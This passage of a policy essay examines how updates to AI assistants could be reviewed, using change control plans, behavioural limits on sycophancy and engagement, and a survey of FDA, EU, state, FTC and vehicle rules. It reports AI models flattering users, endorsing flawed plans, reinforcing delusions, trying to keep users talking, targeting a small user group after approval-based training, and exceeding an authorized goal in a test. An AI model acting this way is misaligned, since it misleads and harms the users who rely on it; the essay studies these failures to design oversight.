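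A large company can run tests of this size. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. But conversations about someone's marriage are harder to grade than coding tasks, so the reviewer would need to spend more on human graders.

The version tested must be the version released, but companies keep adjusting a model until launch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and confusing answers, and that OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. A late change could also make a model worse after it had passed the test. To catch such changes, the company could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, prompt and routing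 rules at the time of the test, and the reviewer could check that the released product matches it.

An update that passes would first run in shadow deployment, then go to 1% of users, then 10%, and finally everyone, with a few days between steps. Staging limits how many people a sudden fault can affect, but it does little about harms that take months to appear.

The plan should also name the version to restore if something goes wrong. The best choice is the most recent version that met every limit, and the company would have to keep it ready to run. A full test could delay the repair of a dangerous fault, so the plan should let the company immediately return to that version or add a cautionary instruction. The company could then have three days to test the fix.

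### Assessing combined effects and vulnerable users

Suppose a company makes three permitted changes to its assistant. It gives the assistant a warmer tone, lets it remember more, and sends more conversations to a faster model that reasons less. Each change passes its tests, but together they give a lonely person an affectionate assistant that remembers every past conversation and thinks less before it replies. The impact assessment should identify such combinations in advance, and the protocol should test them on the finished product.

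The plan should also name the groups who could be harmed most, such as teenagers, people in crisis and very heavy users. Harm to them would barely change an overall average. If an update raised the rate at which the assistant endorses bad plans by 30 percentage points for 1% of its users, the overall rate would rise by only 0.3 points. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues described earlier, a model trained on approval learned to single out a similarly small group.

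The limits should therefore apply to each named group separately, even though each group then needs its own large set of tests. The reviewer can write test conversations in the voice of a frightened 15-year-old, so the company doesn't have to label any real user as vulnerable.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant has 50 million users, and the company's change control plan allows up to 20 updates a year. The plan sets four behavioral limits. Three are non-inferiority margins measured against the original version, using 10,000 independent test conversations per version (or 10,000 pairs of conversations for the quarrels). The fourth is a fixed ceiling, tested on 2,000 long conversations. Each test has a 0.125% error rate, so the risk over 20 updates stays within 2.5%.

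| Behavior | Original version | Limit on the true rate | Highest test result that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a plan with a serious flaw | 10% | 12% | About 10.7% |
| Takes both sides of the same quarrel | 20% | 23% | About 21.2% |
| Tries to keep the user talking after a goodbye | 4% | 5.5% | About 4.6% |
| Reinforces a delusion in a long conversation | 6% | 10% | About 7.9% |

The last column is stricter than the limits because the company has to show that the update didn't meet them just by chance. An unchanged version would pass all four tests about 93% of the time.

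In March, the company retrains the model on newer data to improve its answers about money. The plan lists this kind of change and requires the share of correct answers to rise significantly. The share rises from 81% to 86%. The four limits are 9.4%, 20.3%, 4.1% and 6.2%, so the update passes. The company records the results, tells users what changed and begins the staged release without asking for permission.

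In May, it rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant warmer. The plan allows this too, and people in a small trial like the new tone. But the assistant now endorses 11.4% of the flawed plans, compared with 10% for the original. The measured rise of 1.4 points is within the 2-point limit, but the true rise could be as large as 2.7 points, so the update fails. The company has to record the failure and keep the old prompt. It can try a different wording on new test conversations, which uses up another of its 20 tests for the year.

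In September, the company wants the assistant to start conversations itself, with messages such as "How did the interview go?" The new version passes all four tests, but every test conversation begins with a message from the user, so passing proves little. The plan doesn't list the change and the protocol can't test it, so the feature goes to re-review, much as the FDA's intensive care software needed a new submission before its maker could claim that it could predict emergencies. The reviewer might approve the feature with a fifth limit, on messages sent to people who have stopped replying, or might ask for a trial first.

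### Limits on memory and personalization

Since memory works much like an automatic local adaptation, the plan should set bounds on what it can change. For example, the plan could let memory affect the length of answers, the choice of examples and how gently the assistant puts things, but not whether it mentions a serious problem. If a user who prefers gentle criticism shares a plan for a café, the assistant could praise the idea first, but it would still have to point out that the forecast assumes a full house every weekday.

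The reviewer could test the boundary by writing a few hundred fictional users, each with a year of history. One of them might thank the assistant whenever it agrees and end the conversation whenever it objects. The reviewer would then show the assistant the same flawed plans with each history loaded and with its memory empty. The change control plan could require that how often the assistant endorses the flawed plans differ by no more than 2 percentage points with and without the history.

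The IMDRF says makers should consider how local and global changes affect each other. This matters for assistants because their memories remain after the version that wrote them is replaced. Suppose an old version noted that a user "responds badly to negativity". A new version might treat the note as an instruction to avoid criticism, even though the old version never did. Makers should therefore test every global update on the fictional histories again, including notes written by earlier versions.

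This would not cover everything, because fictional histories may differ from real ones and nobody outside the company can inspect real memories without intruding on users. A yearly sample from users who agree to share their memories would help, though those with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to agree.

### Drift without an update

An assistant can also get worse without anyone intending to change it. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. In their own trial, a database function written by the same model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect an unannounced change in the provider's systems, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference may have been due to chance.

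A change control plan for an assistant would need tests on a schedule as well as before each update. Every month, the reviewer could test the public app against the plan's limits, using ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as the reviewer's. Any result over a limit would count as a breach, whatever the cause, and the company would have a fixed time to find the cause or restore a version that passes.

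Scheduled tests can't detect a change in the users. If people start bringing an assistant more desperate problems, the test conversations stay the same and so do the scores. A sample of live conversations would show a rise in bad endorsements, but not whether the users or the product had changed.

### A group that keeps the old version

A fixed-version group can help separate the two. The company keeps a small, randomly chosen set of users on the original weights, prompt and routing, and compares them with everyone else. Suppose in January graders find bad endorsements in 8% of sampled conversations in both groups. By December the rate is 12% among users who got the updates and 11% in the fixed group. The updates account for about 1 point of the 4-point rise, and the other 3 points come from something that affected both groups, such as riskier questions or a year of accumulated memories.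 Turning memory off for half of the fixed group would help separate these two causes.

The group has to be chosen at random to be useful, which raises the question of consent. Companies already assign people to versions in A/B tests, often without asking, but those tests usually last days or weeks. Keeping someone on an old version for a year is a bigger imposition. Asking for volunteers to keep the old version would draw people who are attached to it, like those who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. It would be better to get people's consent to random assignment before assigning them, and to let them leave at any time. The FDA similarly asks device makers whether users can decline an update.

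Some members of the group will end up with a worse product. Security fixes should go to everyone, and the plan should specify in advance when the comparison must end. For example, if a new version clearly responds better to suicidal users, the company should move the whole group to it, even though that means losing information. The company could also exclude minors and anyone who shows signs of crisis, but it would then learn nothing about the people it most needs to protect. After the comparison ends, the reviewer can still run the old version on test conversations without exposing anyone to it.

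### A warning rule for engagement and welfare

If engagement rises while users report doing worse, the company should have to explain why, even if the evidence is too weak to block an update. Rising engagement alone is not a reason to intervene, because people also use a product more when it improves.

In the invented example, the company surveys 5,000 new respondents a month from the fixed-version group and 5,000 from everyone else. It asks about loneliness, dependence on the assistant and regret after following its advice. The plan requires a warning when two things are true:

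- People with the updates use the assistant at least 2% more than the fixed group.
- They do worse on any of the three welfare measures, by a margin that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

After the March update, use is 4% higher, and 7% of people with the update regret following the assistant's advice, compared with 6% in the fixed group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. This evidence would be far too weak for a binding limit, but it triggers the warning. The company must tell the reviewer within a week and stop changing reward signals, tone and memory. It then has 30 days to find a harmless explanation or restore the previous version.

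If use stays above the threshold and the updates do no harm, a rule this sensitive would still produce about 1.7 false warnings a year across three independent measures. Requiring the same measure to look bad two months in a row would reduce that to about one a decade, but a harmful version would stay in use for another month. Acting after one bad month seems better here, because a false warning means an investigation and a delay for the company, and nobody loses the product.

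The rule relies on surveys, so it can't detect harm that users don't recognize. It also misses updates that harm people without making them use the assistant more, so a large enough fall in a welfare measure should trigger re-review by itself.

### The April 2025 update under the plan

Suppose OpenAI had agreed to a plan like this when it released GPT-4o, with that first version as the frozen baseline. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff would have first checked the update against the list of permitted changes. Under the table of layers, a new signal based on approval needs re-review, so the update would have stopped at this check, before anyone tested it.

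This clause was the most likely to catch the update, but it could have failed in two ways. OpenAI might have asked for "better use of user feedback" as a permitted change, and a reviewer might have agreed, since a thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer. OpenAI had also reportedly been training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, so it could have argued that thumbs ratings were the same kind of signal as those choices, and the plan let it adjust existing signals.

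If the update had got past the list, testing the changes in combination would not have stopped it by itself, because the combined version did well on the tests OpenAI had. A limit on sycophancy probably would have, given how heavily the new version flattered people, but only if it measured the right kind of sycophancy. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* quotes an exchange, reported by CNN, in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. The invented limit on flawed plans could have caught behavior like that, but a test of whether the model gives in when a user insists on a wrong fact might have missed it.

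OpenAI's expert testers had said that something felt slightly off. The plan as described doesn't cover such remarks, but it could require that any unresolved concern from a tester go to the reviewer. That rule would have delayed this update, along with many harmless ones, since testers often dislike a new style at first.

The warning rule would have missed the new version. People who tried it came back more often, which met the rule's first condition, but OpenAI had no measure of welfare to compare with that increase. Even monthly surveys would have been too slow, because the version was fully released for only a few days. Surveys would have had a better chance of catching a problem with the previous version, GG, which had been in use for about a month and already worried some people at the company.

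The rollback clause also depends on GG. OpenAI restored GG, which its chief executive considered too sycophantic. Under the plan, OpenAI could have restored GG only if it had met the sycophancy limit, measured against the original GPT-4o. If it had failed, OpenAI would not have released it in the first place. But if the plan had begun in March 2025 with GG as the baseline, GG would have passed by definition. Either way, the plan would have allowed OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt on Sunday night.

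Some of this is probably hindsight. The general risk was known, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so a reviewer in 2024 could reasonably have insisted on a limit. The reviewer is much less likely to have thought of medication, anger and impulsive decisions, or to have chosen a pass mark that separated this update from earlier ones.

Companies often write such tests after something has gone wrong. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized goal when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the real product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A plan should require a new test after every serious incident, but that test comes too late for the first people harmed. The list of permitted reward signals depends less on hindsight, because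 the reviewer who wrote it would only have had to suspect that training on approval could go wrong, without knowing how.

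## Which laws already require review when an AI system changes?

Makers of medical devices, recruitment software and cars may need a new assessment when they change their products. No US or EU law appears to require outside review of an ordinary update to a general-purpose assistant on the grounds that it might harm users' welfare. Even if all the rules described below had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI could have released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without anyone's permission.

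### Why the FDA does not review ChatGPT

Software is a medical device only if it is meant for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that this depends on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling, which the agency can infer from what they say about the product and how they design and distribute it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the company needs no marketing submission to release or change it. Section 515C, which excuses device makers from some filings, is therefore irrelevant to ChatGPT.

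Many people nevertheless use assistants for something close to treatment. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that such everyday use complicates the idea of an intended use.

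The FDA updated two relevant policies in January 2026. One, *General Wellness* (2026), interprets a 2016 law under which software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. The policy covers only low-risk products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists promoting relaxation and managing stress among the claims the policy allows. The update mainly concerned wearable sensors, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that it does not specifically address AI products.

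The other policy concerns software that helps health professionals make decisions, so it doesn't apply to chatbots that advise the public. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. Arnold & Porter says one consideration is whether the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

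The treatment of a chatbot that gives emotional support therefore depends largely on how the company presents it:

- If the company sells it as a treatment for depression, it is a device. The maker needs authorization and could include a change control plan.
- If the company sells it for relaxation or managing stress, it is probably a wellness product, provided the risk is low.
- If it is a general assistant that a lonely person happens to confide in, it is probably not a device at all.

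The same model could power all three products, so a harmful update could reach users of all three. Only the first company would have to check whether the update needed FDA review.

Speakers at the FDA advisory committee's November 2025 meeting disagreed about this boundary. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called it flawed because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that well-designed products of this kind are low risk and don't need overly prescriptive new rules. Zuckerman's objection is especially strong for updates. A company that starts advertising its stress app as a treatment for anxiety will probably need the FDA's authorization. But an update that makes the app more likely to endorse a delusion doesn't change the marketing,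 so nothing automatically prompts a review.

### The EU's counterpart to a change control plan

The EU's AI Act contains a rule much like the one behind PCCPs. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to *Recital 128*, a new operating system or software architecture may be enough.

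Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. As with a PCCP, the company specifies the changes during the initial review and makes them later. The exception mentions only learning systems, but Article 3(23) has a similar effect for other updates because its definition of substantial modification excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

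The EU rule is looser than the FDA's in two ways. The FDA reviews every plan itself, whereas providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses carry out their own conformity assessments. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, while the Act requires a detailed description of the changes but doesn't limit their number.

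According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), this gives providers a strategic choice, because a provider that defines the first assessment broadly may avoid later ones. CERRE is a regulation think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

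- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer lowers the score needed to make the shortlist, without changing any code.
- The software's vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* also finds the definition vague, particularly for products built on general-purpose models. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

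A planned update to one AI system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. The first system's maker improves the scores under a change control plan. The second system, though unchanged, now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

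In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. As of June, they had not formally adopted the change.

### Why most assistants fall outside the high-risk rules

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not companionship or everyday personal advice. CERRE also points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment. Without one, there is no assessed purpose or performance to compare an update with.

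An AI assistant can become part of a high-risk system if someone gives it a purpose the Act lists. A company that builds a recruiting tool on an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have the tool assessed. CERRE finds it less clear what happens when human resources staff ask their ordinary AI office assistant to compare candidates. In both cases, the Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect the job applicants and give no extra protection to the person asking the assistant for advice.

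Article 5 of the Act could protect that person, because it applies to all AI systems. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation. An assistant trained to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving might break this rule. But Article 5 doesn't require a company to test an update before releasing it, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a slight increase in flattery was manipulation.

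The Act may also affect how companies test updates. It exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE says it is unclear whether this includes A/B tests. A strict reading would burden routine testing, while a lenient one would leave the people in those tests with little protection.

### The EU code of practice for powerful models

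Separate rules in the AI Act cover the models behind assistants. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Developers must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

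Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring a review before ChatGPT changes. But OpenAI decides for itself whether an update has undermined its earlier reasoning, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release.

The code would also probably not have applied to the harm done by the GPT-4o update. Developers must always assess four risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't describe unintended flattery well. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A company could conclude that widespread sycophancy is one of these, but the code doesn't require it to, and sets no limit on sycophancy.

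### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, deals more directly with users' welfare. It covers chatbots that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it.

As enacted, SB 243 requires the operator to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year on how many referrals the chatbot has made. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

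Updating a chatbot does not trigger any requirement under this law. If a new version stopped referring suicidal users to a crisis service, the operator might be liable, but nobody outside the company would have to test the version before its release. The break reminder is the only requirement that deals with engagement. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging heavier use, and to submit to regular outside audits. Legislators dropped both requirements before passing the bill.

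New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar but narrower, and it doesn't require a review of updates either. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users of every age at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### State laws on frontier models

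California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws about the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it sets its own threshold, but the public can read it. The report can come out on the same day as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before the release.

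SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. Harm from an assistant giving thousands of people bad personal advice, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

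New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. One such choice could be how closely to examine developers' definitions of a substantial modification.

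### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An update that made an assistant more manipulative might be unfair, particularly because users can't see the change or refuse it. A company that promised to test for sycophancy and then didn't might have deceived its customers.

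In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

The FTC opened a separate investigation in summer 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law by both companies. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. No reporting so far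 shows that the agency is asking about sycophancy or how the companies approve updates.

The FTC normally acts after a product has reached the public, but it can require reviews of later changes as part of a settlement. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. Facebook did these reviews itself, and an independent assessor checked the wider privacy program. A settlement with an AI company could require similar reviews for sycophancy or emotional dependence, but it would bind only that company, and the FTC would first have to build a case against it. According to Curi, Anthropic has warned investors that the current investigation could lead to changes in the design of its models.

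### How car makers handle software updates

UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, requires car makers to check every software update. In these places, a new type of vehicle needs government approval before it goes on sale. The maker can often install updates over the internet, and an update to the brakes or steering could change how the approved vehicle behaves.

The regulation requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system. An approval authority or its technical service inspects the system, and the certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must:

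1. Identify which vehicles and systems the update will affect.
2. Assess whether it changes anything that the authority relied on when it approved the vehicle.
3. Assess whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval.
4. Record the reasoning and, if the update affects the approval, obtain an extension or a new approval before releasing it.

The manufacturer can usually document an update that improves the music player and go ahead, but a change to how automatic steering works may need approval. As under a PCCP, the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs approval. The authority has checked that the manufacturer has a reliable way of making that decision, whereas under a PCCP the FDA agrees to a list of future changes.

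An assistant's developer could adopt this approach more easily than a complete list of changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that outside users of AI models can't confirm which version they are using. The vehicle rules also solve this problem for vehicles by letting manufacturers give the software relevant to each approval an identification number. Inspectors can read the number from the vehicle, and it changes when the approval has to change.

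But Regulation 156 works because other regulations already set standards for how brakes and steering must perform. An authority reviewing an assistant would have no such standard for personal advice. It could check that the company had considered how each update would affect users, but it wouldn't know which effects were acceptable. The United States doesn't use this system for vehicles; car makers certify their own, and the federal government can order a recall if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe.

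### Proposals for reviewing model updates

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes this kind of review for general-purpose models. The Future Society published it on an OECD website, though the OECD does not necessarily endorse it. The proposal calls for clear thresholds for when an update needs a new risk assessment, standard public documentation for every change, and monitoring of how model behavior changes over time. It would encourage safety improvements, which were the focus of only 4.8% of the updates The Future Society examined.

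The article uses the GPT-4o update as a warning, but its proposed scheme might not have caught the problem. OpenAI could have described a change in personality as a minor improvement, which wouldn't need a full assessment. The scheme's monitoring might have revealed the problem later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines stricter federal legislation based on five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

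*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would examine each company's safety practices. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for such research.

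Mandatory outside testing with the power to block releases is the part of the FDA's system that AI assistants most obviously lack. But Amodei's testing is aimed at biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Retraining an existing assistant to be warmer would probably not count as a new frontier model, and even if it did, tests for dangerous capabilities could miss a rise in flattery. The embedded evaluators' job would be to examine safety controls, though they might hear about such a problem, as some of OpenAI's staff did in April 2025.

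Legislators could use the same testers and blocking power to protect users' welfare by adding behavioral limits to the tests and requiring testing when an existing assistant changes. Stanton reports that Democrats plan to take up AI regulation when they gain control of Congress in January 2027, but that one expert expects President Trump to veto it.

### The rules compared

| Regime | What counts as a change | Who reviews it | Is user welfare covered? |
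|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | A significant change to a medical device, unless an authorized plan covers it | The FDA | Only the safety and effectiveness of medical uses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification that the first assessment did not plan | The provider, or an outside body for some products | Only for listed uses and regulated products |
| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Only if the harm is systemic |
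| California and New York companion laws | Updates trigger nothing | Nobody before release | Partly, mainly suicide and self-harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, which publishes a report | No |
| FTC powers | Updates trigger nothing, unless a settlement says so | The FTC, usually after release | Yes, if a practice is unfair or deceptive |
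| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a vehicle's approval | The manufacturer, then the approval authority | Only through vehicle standards such as safety |
| Amodei's outline | Training a new frontier model or using it internally | Government agencies or licensed testers | No |

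## Would companies that profit from engagement comply in substance?

For now, a change control plan would be voluntary for the developer of an AI assistant. It is voluntary for device makers too, but it spares them reviews that the law would otherwise require.

A plan is worth roughly what a company saves by avoiding reviews, minus what it spends preparing the plan and staying within it. A device maker that expects to retrain its model several times may save more than it spends. OpenAI and Meta have no such reviews to avoid, so they would spend money on a plan, and perhaps lose engagement, without saving anything. To make plans attractive to companies that offer AI assistants, lawmakers would have to copy the duty to seek review along with the plan itself, or find another reward.

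### Rewards other than skipping a review

Legal protection is one possible incentive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. A legislature could similarly protect developers of AI assistants from some claims if the developers followed an authorized plan. Companies facing lawsuits over their chatbots would value this. But if the plan's limits were weak, injured users would lose those claims and get little in return.

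Customers could also demand a plan. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervising AI laboratories by contract while legislators write a law, suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with them. A school district, for example, could buy only assistants that have a plan. The company might then offer a plan for the school version but not for its consumer app. *Who Can Say No?* also concedes that contracts bind laboratories least when the stakes are highest, because a laboratory can withdraw, restructure or move the disputed work somewhere the contract doesn't reach.

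### For and against an approval requirement

The more direct solution is to require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends an approval gate for foundation models just before wide release. At that point, a regulator can identify many of the risks before they spread.

The developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, so a regulator with less expertise wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous. A former FDA chief counsel told the institute that companies have an interest in educating the agency because the burden of proof is on them. The same would be true of an assistant's developer, which holds most of the evidence about how updates affect its users. The institute also wants developers to document and share planned and foreseeable changes, much as device makers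 do in a PCCP.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government license that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments. They see problems with applying it simplistically to the most advanced models. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, the risks can spread, and responsibility is divided among many companies. But they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help with some of these problems.

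Most of these objections are weaker when applied to how an assistant treats its users. ChatGPT is a named product, one company controls most of it, and much of the harm falls on the person using it. The experiments are a greater difficulty because researchers still have few measures of user welfare on which a regulator could base a license.

*Certified Safe* (2024) supports seriously considering approval regulation but says regulators need to put several other measures in place first. The Ada Lovelace Institute also acknowledges that high compliance costs could favor large companies, and that the FDA is used to judging products in narrow contexts.

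The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked, and it considers the danger especially high for products that create expressive content. This worry is reasonable for behavioral limits, because an official who decides which answers count as flattery, or which beliefs count as delusions, could use that power to influence what an assistant tells people about politics. Narrow limits, published grading rules and a right to appeal in court would reduce the danger.

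The US government considered mandatory review in 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. But President Trump's June 2 executive order expressly created no licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The order does provide for a government benchmark, which the Just Security article describes as a foundation for mandatory review later, but the benchmark would measure dangerous cybersecurity capabilities rather than how an assistant treats its users.

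### What gave drug regulation its force

In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded the next year by requiring review of new drugs before sale. The FDA later refused to approve thalidomide, which caused deaths and severe birth defects in other countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits that refusal with strengthening the agency's reputation for safety. In 1962, Congress also required substantial evidence that new drugs worked.

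Companies and the FDA also agree before a trial on its endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether the product succeeded. This makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. If the results are poor, the agency can refuse approval, and if problems appear later, it can order label changes or withdraw authorization. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA highest for accountability among the regimes it compares, largely because of these powers.

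The FDA must also reject a change control plan submitted with an application for premarket approval if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls break the agency's quality rules. A company with poor internal controls therefore shouldn't get permission to approve its own updates.

Regulators of AI assistants have only part of this. They could agree on endpoints for severe failures, such as reinforcing a delusion, but not yet for most everyday advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that an approval gate could begin with transparency requirements and exploratory evidence, and that regulators could specify the evidence more precisely as standards emerge. This approach would help define endpoints, but a regulator would still need the power to refuse an update. A new agency would also need funding and would have to earn its reputation. The FDA has about 18,000 employees and a budget of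 around $8 billion, roughly half of which comes from mandatory industry fees.

Even with an approval requirement, a company could write a plan that satisfied the regulator but changed little in practice. Other industries offer examples of how this could happen.

### Limits that are too loose

A company negotiating its own limits will propose ones it can easily meet. In device regulation, the standard can also loosen gradually. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews of the 510(k) route that found "predicate creep", in which each generation of devices resembles the last, but the series slowly moves away from the use the FDA originally approved.

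A frozen baseline prevents this kind of creep, but the reviewer still has to choose the margin. The best remedy is to make the company state the margin as the number of people affected. Suppose each of an assistant's 50 million users asks about one badly flawed plan a year. A margin of 2 percentage points would then permit up to a million more endorsements of such plans every year. The company would have to explain what users gain in exchange, and the reviewer could tighten the limit when competing products achieved a lower rate.

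### Limits that leave out the profitable behavior

A plan could contain strict limits on weapons advice and none on flattery. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' ability to persuade people, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations after release.

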